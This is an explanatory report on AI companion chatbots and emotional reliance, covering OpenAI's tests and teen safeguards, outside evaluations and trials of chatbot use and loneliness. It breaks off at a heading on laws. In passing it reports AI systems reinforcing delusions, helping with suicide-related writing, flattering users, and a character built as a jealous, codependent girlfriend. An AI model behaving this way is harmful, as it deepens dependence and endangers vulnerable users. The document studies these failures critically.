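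OpenAI published an example of how it wanted a chatbot to respond when a user writes that they like talking to AI more than to real people. The chatbot answers that it is glad they enjoy the conversation, but that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It then asks what makes talking to it easier. The reply points the user towards other people, but it also claims a feeling and invites another message, which is mild relationship-seeking. It is hard to answer a lonely person kindly without doing one or the other.

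### How OpenAI tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI classes a reply as undesired if it supports unhealthy emotional dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*. Ordinary friendliness is allowed. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 conversations chosen for their difficulty, and a second language model judged whether each reply broke the policy. The October version complied 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the 15 August version.

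That is a large improvement, but OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the model to follow it and built the grader. The earlier version is also a weak baseline because OpenAI had just made it warmer, and some of the gain may have come from undoing a side effect of that change.

Clinicians provided a more independent check, although they too were working with OpenAI. They found that the new model gave 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on 507 examples involving emotional reliance. The automated test implies a 94% drop, from 50 undesired answers in 100 to 3. The two comparisons used different older models, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated grader was lenient, but the clinicians' figure is safer to quote.

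The clinicians' agreement rate of 71% to 77% also covers emotional reliance, and some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two clinicians who each rejected half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. From that baseline, the real clinicians got only about 42% to 54% of the way to perfect agreement. A score of 97% therefore measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's rules, on a subject where experts often disagree about the right answer.

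OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies about emotional reliance had fallen by about 80% in real conversations. This figure, too, comes only from the company, and it covers only what ChatGPT wrote. None of these tests tracked whether users saw more of their friends or felt less need for the chatbot.

The tests made emotional reliance a factor in OpenAI's release decisions, which it had not been when the company shipped the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. It became a standard check before release with GPT-5.1 that November, according to the model's system card. In later tests, a simulated user converses with the model, reacting to each answer and trying to draw out a bad one. The table shows the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance in several of its tests.

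| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations, October 2025 | 50% (GPT-5, August version) | 97% (GPT-5, October version) |
| Long simulated conversations, August 2026 | 98.9% (GPT-5.5 Instant, June version) | 96.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Stricter rules for under-18s, August 2026 | 93.7% (GPT-5.5 Instant, June version) | 92.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Spoken conversations, invented prompts | 72% (Advanced Voice Mode) | 91% (GPT-Live-1) |

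Each row uses different conversations, so the two models can be compared only within a row. The voice result, from OpenAI's report on GPT-Live, is encouraging because participants in the month-long MIT experiment had talked to the older system.

In the August 2026 results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the share of replies that broke the policy in long simulated conversations rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. OpenAI did not find this change statistically significant and saw no increase when it tried the model with real users. Even a small failure rate adds up over a long conversation. If each reply had an independent 3.9% chance of breaking the policy, 55% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one failure, compared with 20% at the older rate. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both percentages lower. The simulated conversations were also designed to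 provoke failures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six tests for under-18s, including the one on emotional reliance. OpenAI used simulated mental-health conversations again in its October tests of *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

### What outside testers found

Developers' scores can't be compared with each other because each company chooses its own conversations and definition of a bad reply. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, tested 77 versions of models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with the same 157 simulated users, who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Automated judges scored more than 50,000 conversations for 14 behaviours that the researchers defined with over 30 clinical experts.

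In Transluce's tests, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Recent models almost never endorsed suicide, and they put people in touch with human help more often. This is the best evidence that retraining has made a difference, and it applies to more than one company. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, so they may have behaved somewhat differently in the apps people used.

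Many of the remaining failures looked like ordinary help with a task. A model might help write a farewell note, or a story about suicide whose details suggested it was about the user. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that models increasingly do this while urging the person, in the same reply, to seek support. Counting hotline mentions would therefore not detect these failures.

Transluce also had special access to compare the companies' apps with the underlying models. The apps showed banners listing sources of help, but were not generally safer in these simulated crises. Most of the improvement therefore presumably came from training rather than from what the companies had built around their models.

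The conversations contained just over a million messages in all, an average of about 20 each, which is far fewer than a companion user exchanges in a month. The company Mpathic asked trained psychologists to hold longer conversations with chatbots and found that the chatbots' advice tended to get worse as the conversations went on. Most models also missed subtle signs of risk, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). AI developers pay Mpathic to improve their models, so it has an incentive to find faults it can help fix, but also to keep its clients happy.

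None of this outside work measured attachment in people who were not in crisis, so for use like Ayrin's, the evidence for the improvements in the table comes from OpenAI's own tests.

### Switching models and suggesting breaks

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending emotionally sensitive conversations to GPT-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* describes how software looks for signs of distress and switches models mid-chat. OpenAI had trained the GPT-5 models to give "safe completions", which help as far as is safe instead of simply refusing, so someone who asks a dangerous question may get a partial answer and some support.

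A little outside evidence supports preferring a reasoning model. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, found that GPT-5 set fewer boundaries on sensitive prompts and referred people to human help less often than o3, an older reasoning model, according to Particle News' *OpenAI refines GPT-5 after backlash, flags faster path to GPT-6*. But OpenAI's figures for real conversations don't separate the effects of switching models and retraining them.

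Switching models in sensitive conversations also strengthened GPT-4o users' complaint that OpenAI was patronising them by overriding their choice. The company could reasonably answer that a flattering model does the most harm in those conversations, and both points are valid.

OpenAI later gave ChatGPT safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs forward so that the model can recognise a risk that no single message reveals. The company limits them to self-harm and harm to others. Similar notes might help detect attachment, which also builds over hundreds of messages that look harmless one at a time. However, OpenAI would then be keeping a record of how emotionally dependent each customer seemed.

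Break reminders are the simplest of these measures. After a long session, a message suggests stopping for a while, and the user can dismiss it. Teenagers get them more often, with added emphasis that ChatGPT is an AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. It is unknown whether the reminders reduce dependence. OpenAI could find out fairly easily by showing them to a random half of heavy users and giving both halves a questionnaire a month later. A reminder would probably work best on someone who had lost track of time, so it may have done less for Ayrin, whose phone was already counting her hours with Leo.

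### Parents and the problem of age

OpenAI introduced parental controls in late September 2025, a month after the Raines filed their suit. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or switch off its voice and memory. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* reports that teenagers can undo the link, but the parent is notified. Parents cannot read the conversations, but they receive alerts in a few high-risk situations, such as signs of self-harm. OpenAI added eating disorders to these situations in August 2026.

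An alert could save a teenager's life, but it could also expose them to a parent they fear or persuade them to stop confiding in anyone. Sending limited information is a compromise between those risks. OpenAI has ranked teenagers' safety above their privacy and freedom in general terms, according to AiNews' *OpenAI balances teen safety, privacy and age prediction in AI*.

A bigger weakness is that the alerts only work if parents set them up. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points to social media, where such controls have done little for the majority of families because parents find them confusing or never turn them on. Teenagers whose parents aren't very involved are less likely to have a linked account, and may be more likely to turn to a chatbot for company.

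Other protections apply by default, but OpenAI must first identify which users are under 18. Since January 2026 it has estimated age from the age a user gives and from signals such as how long the account has existed and what time of day it is used. If the system is unsure, it assumes the user is a teenager. An adult wrongly treated as a teenager can prove their age, for instance with a selfie checked by an outside company.

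Even a good age estimate would misplace many people. If 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults correctly, it would put 90 minors and 90 adults in the teen version of ChatGPT and miss 10 minors. Half the people in the teen version would then be adults. Treating doubtful cases as teenagers catches more minors but misplaces more adults, who must then either accept the teen version or prove their identity to a service that may already hold their intimate conversations.

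Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has placed users it believes are under 18 in ChatGPT for Teens. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot must avoid romantic talk, must not foster dependence and must never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. It also should not call itself a friend. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that the company had listed the cues that might lead a teenager to "develop a relationship to it".

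Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, describes accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, and others registered to 17-year-olds with no link. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that the group found failures in five areas and rated the product an "unacceptable risk". Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, wrote that the promised guardrails weren't working.

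This verdict covers much more than emotional reliance, and the group campaigns for stricter rules. But the verdict contradicts OpenAI's scores less than it seems to. A model that scores 92% still breaks the stricter emotional-reliance rules in 8 of 100 difficult replies, and a persistent tester or some teenagers will find one of those eight within an afternoon.

### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

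Character.AI went further than these measures when it announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. They could still use the characters to make videos and stories. The company also began checking users' ages with its own software and an outside service.

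Retraining a chatbot requires someone to decide which replies to a lonely 14-year-old are safe. A complete ban avoids that decision, but it also takes companions away from children who are attached to them. Four weeks' notice and a falling limit were kinder than Replika's overnight change in 2023, but nobody has published a before-and-after comparison like the one De Freitas and colleagues made for Replika. It is also unclear what these teenagers did instead. Some may have spent the time with friends, while others could have lied about their age or used a few lines of instructions to make a similar character with a general-purpose chatbot.

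### Where the companies stand on companionship

Anthropic has distanced itself the most from romantic uses. It offers Claude only to adults, trains it to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, and uses classifiers to detect a crisis and show sources of support. Google says Gemini has safeguards against conversations that resemble a real relationship. Both companies told Axios in August 2026 that they were still improving how their chatbots respond to people in distress. These safeguards haven't made either product reliable for troubled teenagers. Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory reported that November that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI all regularly missed signs of mental-health conditions common among young people.

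Meta has been more welcoming to companionship. In spring 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants more, and suggested that AI could meet part of that need. Meta lets people create and talk to AI characters in its apps. It told Dupré, in *Fundamentally Unsafe*, that Common Sense Media had run its test before important updates for teenagers. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version. In 2026 Common Sense Media still rated Meta AI "Unacceptable", worse than the "High" risk it gave GPT-5.

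xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built companionship into its general-purpose chatbot. In July 2025 it added animated characters to the Grok app for paying customers. The best known, Ani, is a young woman in anime style whose instructions described a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user. The app kept a score of her affection, and a high enough score unlocked more sexual behaviour. OpenAI's tests would count much of this as failure. xAI sold it as a feature, and an adult who pays for a jealous girlfriend is at least choosing one knowingly, which Ayrin's husband might have said of Leo.

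OpenAI's position is the least clear. The GPT-6 Astra card states that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. But the company also offers warmth as a setting, and in October 2025 Sam Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations from December, on the principle of treating adults like adults. The feature did not launch that month. According to Mashable's *OpenAI says new model GPT-5.2 is safer for mental health* (2025), GPT-5.2, released in December, refused fewer requests for sexualised text and scored better on emotional reliance.

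Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI had postponed its "adult mode" several times and no longer gave a launch date. The August version of GPT-5.6 still had a filter meant to block graphic erotic text for all users. Opening erotic chat to adults requires a reliable way to keep children out, so mistakes in estimating age matter here too.

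Adults who wanted GPT-4o back accused OpenAI of treating them like children. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the company knows how to make its chatbot less harmful but gives the full benefit only to teenagers. OpenAI could easily give adults the option of a chatbot that never implies it has feelings. Elgan wants more than an option, which would do little for people like Ayrin, who asked ChatGPT to be possessive and would have left the setting off.

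## Later experiments on attachment and loneliness

OpenAI's rules for teenagers rest on the assumption that people grow less attached to a chatbot that never claims to have feelings. Kirk and colleagues tested a similar idea in spring 2025 on the 2,028 British adults they had surveyed about companionship, and published the results that December. Their experiment and most of those that followed lasted for weeks, like the one by OpenAI and MIT. Several also included a group of people who did not use a chatbot during the study, which the OpenAI and MIT experiment lacked.

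### Setting the dose of friendliness

A developer can write instructions that make a chatbot friendlier or colder, but a user can override them with her own, as Ayrin did. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked for a change of manner halfway through a chat, for example with "talk to me like we're close friends". Chatbots that relied on written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking. In a month-long experiment, some participants would probably have made such requests, which would have reduced the differences between the groups.

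The researchers therefore used a steering vector, which changes the model from the inside. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which software adds to those numbers while the model is running. Kirk and colleagues added theirs at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024:

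$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

- $h$ is the model's own list of numbers for a token.
- $v$ is the steering vector.
- $\lambda$ is the dose. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 the software adds the whole vector, and at −1 it subtracts it.
- $h'$ is the list that the next layer receives.

To find $v$, the researchers had language models write thousands of pairs of replies to the same message. One reply in each pair sought a relationship, for instance by claiming feelings or past experiences, and the other avoided one. Without changing the model's weights, they then adjusted $v$ so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

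In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily more sociable as the dose rose, with little loss of coherence. But the vector also made Llama more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a wider range of doses than the main experiment used. The results therefore can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. They also randomly assigned the conversation topic, either the person's own wellbeing or a debate about British policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. People talked for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. About 91% of people who began the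 four-week version finished it, compared with 39% in the OpenAI and MIT experiment, so dropouts are much less likely to have distorted the results.

### Appeal that faded and sadness that grew

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions (doses of 0.5 and 1) about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (−0.5 and −1) on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings fell slightly for the friendly versions and rose slightly for the cold ones. Over the month, people rated the two kinds equally helpful.

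A reward model trained on ratings of single replies will therefore tend to overestimate how much people go on liking a friendly chatbot.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week people rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", a measure of separation distress. Ratings were 6 points higher with the friendly versions. Across all groups they rose by about 2 points a week, and faster at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, so it may partly reflect the end of a pleasant routine. Over the same month, people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

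Because people may not report their feelings accurately, the researchers also observed their behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a last conversation. Participants earned a fixed wage, so staying to say goodbye took time but earned them nothing extra. 44% stayed. Their odds of staying were twice those of people who had had a single session, which implies that about 28% of that group stayed.

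On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to the friendly versions of the chatbot than to the cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. About 16% of those given the coldest version felt more negative afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Making a chatbot as cold as possible may therefore make the parting worse.

Friendly versions of the chatbot raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI company in future by 6 points, and emotional conversations raised it by 7.5. Neither increase was significant a month after a single session. According to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), people's preferences for emotional support also moved towards AI in OpenAI's month-long study, although nobody had told them to ask it for support.

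After four weeks with the friendly versions, people placed the chatbot 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from "tool" to "friend", and they were 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious or has feelings. The second effect did not appear after a single session.

Memory of earlier conversations made little difference. Even people whose chatbot remembered nothing rated the friendly versions 13 points more personalized than the cold ones. But a month of ten-minute chats gives a chatbot much less to remember than Ayrin gave Leo in a week.

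### The dose that people liked most

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI company all peaked at a friendliness dose of 0.5. At 1, where the chatbot openly displayed emotion and claimed experiences it could not have had, people liked it less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

To see where real products fall on this scale, the researchers gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by almost a point a year. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, more than halfway from the unsteered Llama to the dose that produced the most attachment.

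One unit of dose corresponded to about 2.4 points on a similar scale. The remaining 0.22 units would therefore correspond to about half a point, which would take about seven months at that pace. This projection is rough because the scores come from one reply per prompt, and because OpenAI, for one, has since made its models warmer at some times and less warm at others.

### What a "number needed to harm" of 23 means

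Because averages can hide a minority who are affected badly, Kirk and colleagues fitted separate trends for how much each person liked the chatbot and how much separation distress they felt. The largest group, 45%, came to like the chatbot more and miss it more. Another 23% came to miss it more but like it less. The researchers treat the second pattern as a sign that dependency is forming, because research on addiction distinguishes wanting something from enjoying it.

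They report the effect of friendliness on this pattern as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{p_{\text{exposed}} - p_{\text{control}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{exposed}}$ and $p_{\text{control}}$ are the shares of people affected in the two groups. The number was 23 both for friendly versions against cold ones and for emotional conversations against political ones, so the shares differed by 1/23, or 4.3 percentage points, in each comparison. For the first comparison, this difference and the odds ratio in the paper imply that roughly 25% of people were affected with a friendly chatbot and 21% with a cold one.

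Using a chatbot for companionship usually involves both a friendly manner and personal subjects. The outcome occurred in roughly 27% of people who had both, compared with 18% of people who had neither. That difference of 9.1 percentage points is equivalent to one additional person for every 11.

About two-thirds of the people who showed the pattern under the more intimate conditions would presumably have shown it after a month of discussing government policy with a cold chatbot, so the results do not show that companionship harms one user in 11. The classification also depends on the direction of each trend, not its size, so someone who liked the chatbot one point less and missed it one point more would count.

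On average, liking fell with the friendly versions and rose with the cold ones, so declines were bound to be more common in the friendly groups. The number needed to harm partly restates these average trends in a more alarming unit. The calculation includes no measure of health, so a person could count as harmed without being worse off.

### No improvement in health after a month

Kirk and colleagues measured health separately, using standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact that people answered before and after the month. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Friendly and cold versions led to the same emotional health, and the difference in social health was 0.04 of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from chance. Friendly versions lifted people's mood just after a conversation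 by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who talked about their own lives finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy, a difference that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

The emotional conversations did not necessarily do harm. Compared with people who had a single session, those who debated policy for a month improved by 0.09 of a standard deviation, while those who discussed their feelings stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional group missed out on a benefit. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month. The 0.09 is also near the bottom of its published margin of error, 0.08 to 0.25, when it should be near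 the middle, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

### A chatbot against a stranger, a journal and a word game

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would be better off doing something other than talking to a chatbot. Comparing a friendly chatbot with a cold one can't show this. The participants were 296 students in their first term at university, when many are lonely. For two weeks, each student texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow first-year, chatted daily with a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day.

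The researchers had designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend that listened, validated feelings and checked in. Gizmodo reported that students exchanged about 8 to 10 messages a day, whether they were texting Sam or a person. After two weeks, only the students who had texted another person were less lonely. Sam's users improved a little, but no more than the students who wrote a sentence a day.

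In the short term, students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, according to UBC News. Sam's messages also contained more empathy than those of the human partners. But students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person, and Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks the chance to support someone else may be what a chatbot can't offer.

That is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. A fellow student differs from Sam in many other ways. For example, a student can become a friend after the study ends. The students who had texted a person were the most likely to keep up the habit afterwards.

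Li's team warned against concluding that chatbots make people lonelier, since Sam's users had not become lonelier. The researchers thought a chatbot might do more for isolated people, such as some of the elderly, than for first-year students, who are surrounded by potential friends.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to use Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

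This is reassuring only about large effects. With 78 Replika users and 77 players finishing, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, several times larger than the health effects that Kirk's team found. It could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

The effect also varied among users. Replika users who most wanted company at the start tended to attribute more human qualities to the chatbot, and users who attributed more human qualities to it reported a bigger effect on their social lives, usually a good one. Guingrich and Graziano estimated how much of the link between wanting company and reporting an effect was accounted for by this anthropomorphism. They multiplied the strengths of the two intermediate links, 0.54 and 0.30, to get 0.16, a little over half of the total link of 0.29.

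However, the researchers did not assign anyone to see Replika as more human, so other differences between people could explain these links. Anthropomorphism was not significantly related to scores on the social-health questionnaire. Some users may have felt that Replika was improving their relationships when little had changed.

Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they were still playing the word games or chatting with Replika. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the games were more habit-forming. Most people do not form a habit of using a companion they were paid to try, though this is weak evidence about people who seek one out.

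### Trials with ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots

Most users of general-purpose chatbots have never tried Replika or Sam. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. For three weeks, 60 people talked to it three times a week about whatever was bothering them. Another 44 used ChatMind, an app designed to deliver a short form of therapy, and 43 used neither.

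Scores on a common depression questionnaire improved in both chatbot groups relative to the third group, by 0.44 standard deviations with ChatGPT and 0.47 with ChatMind. The therapy app did not significantly outperform the general chatbot on any measure. This is surprising because there is much more evidence for therapy chatbots, but the trial was too small to establish that the two work equally well.

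The benefit is uncertain. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, wellbeing or scores on a second depression questionnaire. If ChatGPT had no effect and the four measures were unrelated, there would still be a 19% chance that at least one appeared significant. The measures overlap, so the true chance is lower. People in the third group also knew they were getting no help, and the researchers recruited partly through an app from ChatMind's parent company, whose users already hoped an app could help them. The trial did not measure loneliness.

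A much larger trial found the opposite. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any generative AI tool they liked. The other half carried on as usual. Those assigned to the conversations ended up lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those assigned to the conversations still rated them as pleasant.

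The economists had not committed to either outcome. Their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) describes how daily conversations might help people work through their concerns or encourage them to dwell on them, and how a chatbot might encourage human company or replace it. The results fit the pessimistic prediction in both cases. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone a little less inclined to call a friend.

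Because participants were randomly assigned to have the conversations, the result can't be explained by lonely people seeking out chatbots, as it could in the OpenAI and MIT experiment. The trial is therefore the best evidence so far that personal conversations with general-purpose chatbots can increase loneliness.

The effect could still be small. The plan was for about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If the standard deviation on the three-question loneliness scale is 2 points, that would be a difference of 0.12 points, though even that could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

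It is also unclear how much of the harm came from AI. Thinking about one's worries every day on a researcher's instructions might be bad for some people even with pen and paper, and the French trial had no diary group for comparison. Li's trial had one, and the chatbot was no worse than the diary, though a single-sentence diary leaves little room for rumination.

The French and Kuta trials may disagree because their participants differed. Kuta's team recruited people interested in their mental wellbeing and asked for three sessions a week, while the economists used a general survey panel and asked for daily conversations. Kuta's trial was also far smaller, which makes a lucky result more likely. The comparison groups don't explain the disagreement, since both trials compared a chatbot with doing nothing special.

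Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. After two weeks, the 14-day group was less lonely, had met more people in person and had spent more time socializing than the one-day group.

Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion, and about 84% said they used it most often for productivity. In their written answers, people described asking others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Asking a colleague to look over a letter is a small social contact, and a good AI assistant removes the need for it. A chatbot may therefore make people slightly lonelier even if they never confide in it or treat it as a romantic partner.

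This result also warrants caution because people who have agreed to give up AI for a fortnight know what the study is about and may make a special effort to see friends. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they had gone back to AI, which would be odd if using it made people lonely from day to day. They may have revived some friendships, or the experience may have changed how they answered the questions.

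### Following users for a year

No experiment has assigned people to use a chatbot for a year. To study longer periods, researchers have instead followed people who were already using one. These studies can establish which of two things came first, but not that it caused the other.

In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Of those, 108 had stopped using the app. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves.

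The paper's evidence is less direct than its subtitle, which states that sustained companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing. Use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. The link was through use at the end of the year. Heavier users at that point spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two associations, −0.17 and about 0.14, gives −0.02, so someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have wellbeing 0.02 of a standard deviation lower by this route.

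Zhang and colleagues measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so it is unknown which came first, and unhappiness could have led to the heavy use. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were also missing by then.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn's year-long survey of adults in four Western countries, linked chatbot use and isolation in both directions, but the results depended on how it measured loneliness. Greater social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader and more stable measure of social connection. On the broader measure, the only link was that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Only 979 participants completed all four surveys, according to PsyPost, and the researchers called their analyses exploratory.

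Problematic use may depend on why people turn to AI. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, questioned 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment on social and emotional AI use, which had increased people's attachment to the chatbots but not their reported dependence. People who had earlier expressed strong motives for using AI, even practical ones such as learning, had more trouble controlling their use a year later. Using AI to manage their feelings explained more of this link than how often they used it.

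This fits the report by Li, Geng and colleagues of users who start with practical questions and gradually begin confiding in the AI. But the questionnaire on problematic use includes turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness, so part of the link may come from measuring the same thing twice. The researchers also did not measure problematic use at the start, so some participants may already have had the problem.

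*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Reddit users who had engaged with companion chatbots to similar users who had not, and compared how each group's writing changed. The chatbot users expressed more grief and wrote more about other people, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Because people were not randomly assigned to use chatbots, and matching accounts only for differences that appear in the data, troubles that people never mentioned on Reddit could still explain the change.

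A survey taken at a single time is weaker evidence still, and can link AI use to either less loneliness or more. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. Those who used AI for company scored 1.2 points lower on the three-question loneliness scale than those who did not, and the gap was widest among people with few family and friends. But users who were more dependent on AI were lonelier. AI may have comforted the most isolated people, as Li's team suggested it could, or the less lonely among them may have been the ones willing to try it.

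### Why a chat can help when a month does not

The table sets out the main studies. In the last three rows, nobody assigned people to use a chatbot or to avoid one.

| Study | People | Length | System | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | 4 weeks | Llama-3.1-70B | Friendly and cold versions, emotional and political topics | More attachment to friendly versions, no gain in health |
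| Li and colleagues | 296 students | 2 weeks | Sam, a supportive chatbot | Human peer, journal | Only the peer reduced loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks | Replika | Word games | No overall difference |
| Kuta and colleagues | 147 adults | 3 weeks | ChatGPT and ChatMind | No chatbot | Improvement on one of two depression scales |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | 4 weeks | Any generative AI tool | Life as usual | More loneliness |
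| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | AI assistants | 14 days without AI or one | Less loneliness after 14 days without AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 Character.AI users | 12 months | Character.AI | Heavier and lighter users | Continued heavy use went with lower wellbeing |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults | 12 months | Any chatbot | Changes in use over time | Use predicted loneliness on one measure of two |
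| Suh and colleagues | 114 adults | 12 months | Any chatbot | Stronger and weaker motives | Strong motives predicted problematic use |

None of the longer randomized trials found that a chatbot reduced loneliness more than the comparison condition did. That seems to conflict with the findings of De Freitas and colleagues, whose companion chatbot relieved loneliness within 15 minutes and again on each day of a week.

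Much of the disagreement comes from when the researchers measured loneliness. Suppose someone's loneliness is 40 points out of 100 before a chat, 34 after it and 40 again the next morning. Measuring before and after each chat would show 6 points of relief every time, while measuring at the start and end of a month would show none. Both results would be correct. Kirk's and Li's trials each found better moods straight after a chat but no lasting benefit.

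If the chats also replace an occasional dinner with friends, the score at the end of the month might be 41. The person would have felt better after every conversation but still be lonelier overall. The French results resemble this pattern, although the researchers did not measure mood before and after each conversation.

The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. Fifteen minutes with a friendly chatbot compares well with sitting alone doing nothing, but less well with two weeks of messages from another student. People who are housebound or awake at three in the morning may have no such alternative, and none of these trials concentrated on people in that position.

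The models in most of these experiments are also out of date. Llama-3.1-70B was already smaller than the leading models when Kirk's team used it, and OpenAI has since removed GPT-4o, which Kuta's participants used, from ChatGPT. Newer chatbots converse better, which might make them more comforting or harder to give up, but OpenAI has trained its own to discourage dependence. This is less of a problem for the French trial, which took place in 2026 and whose participants used whichever AI tool they preferred.

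## Laws and regulators

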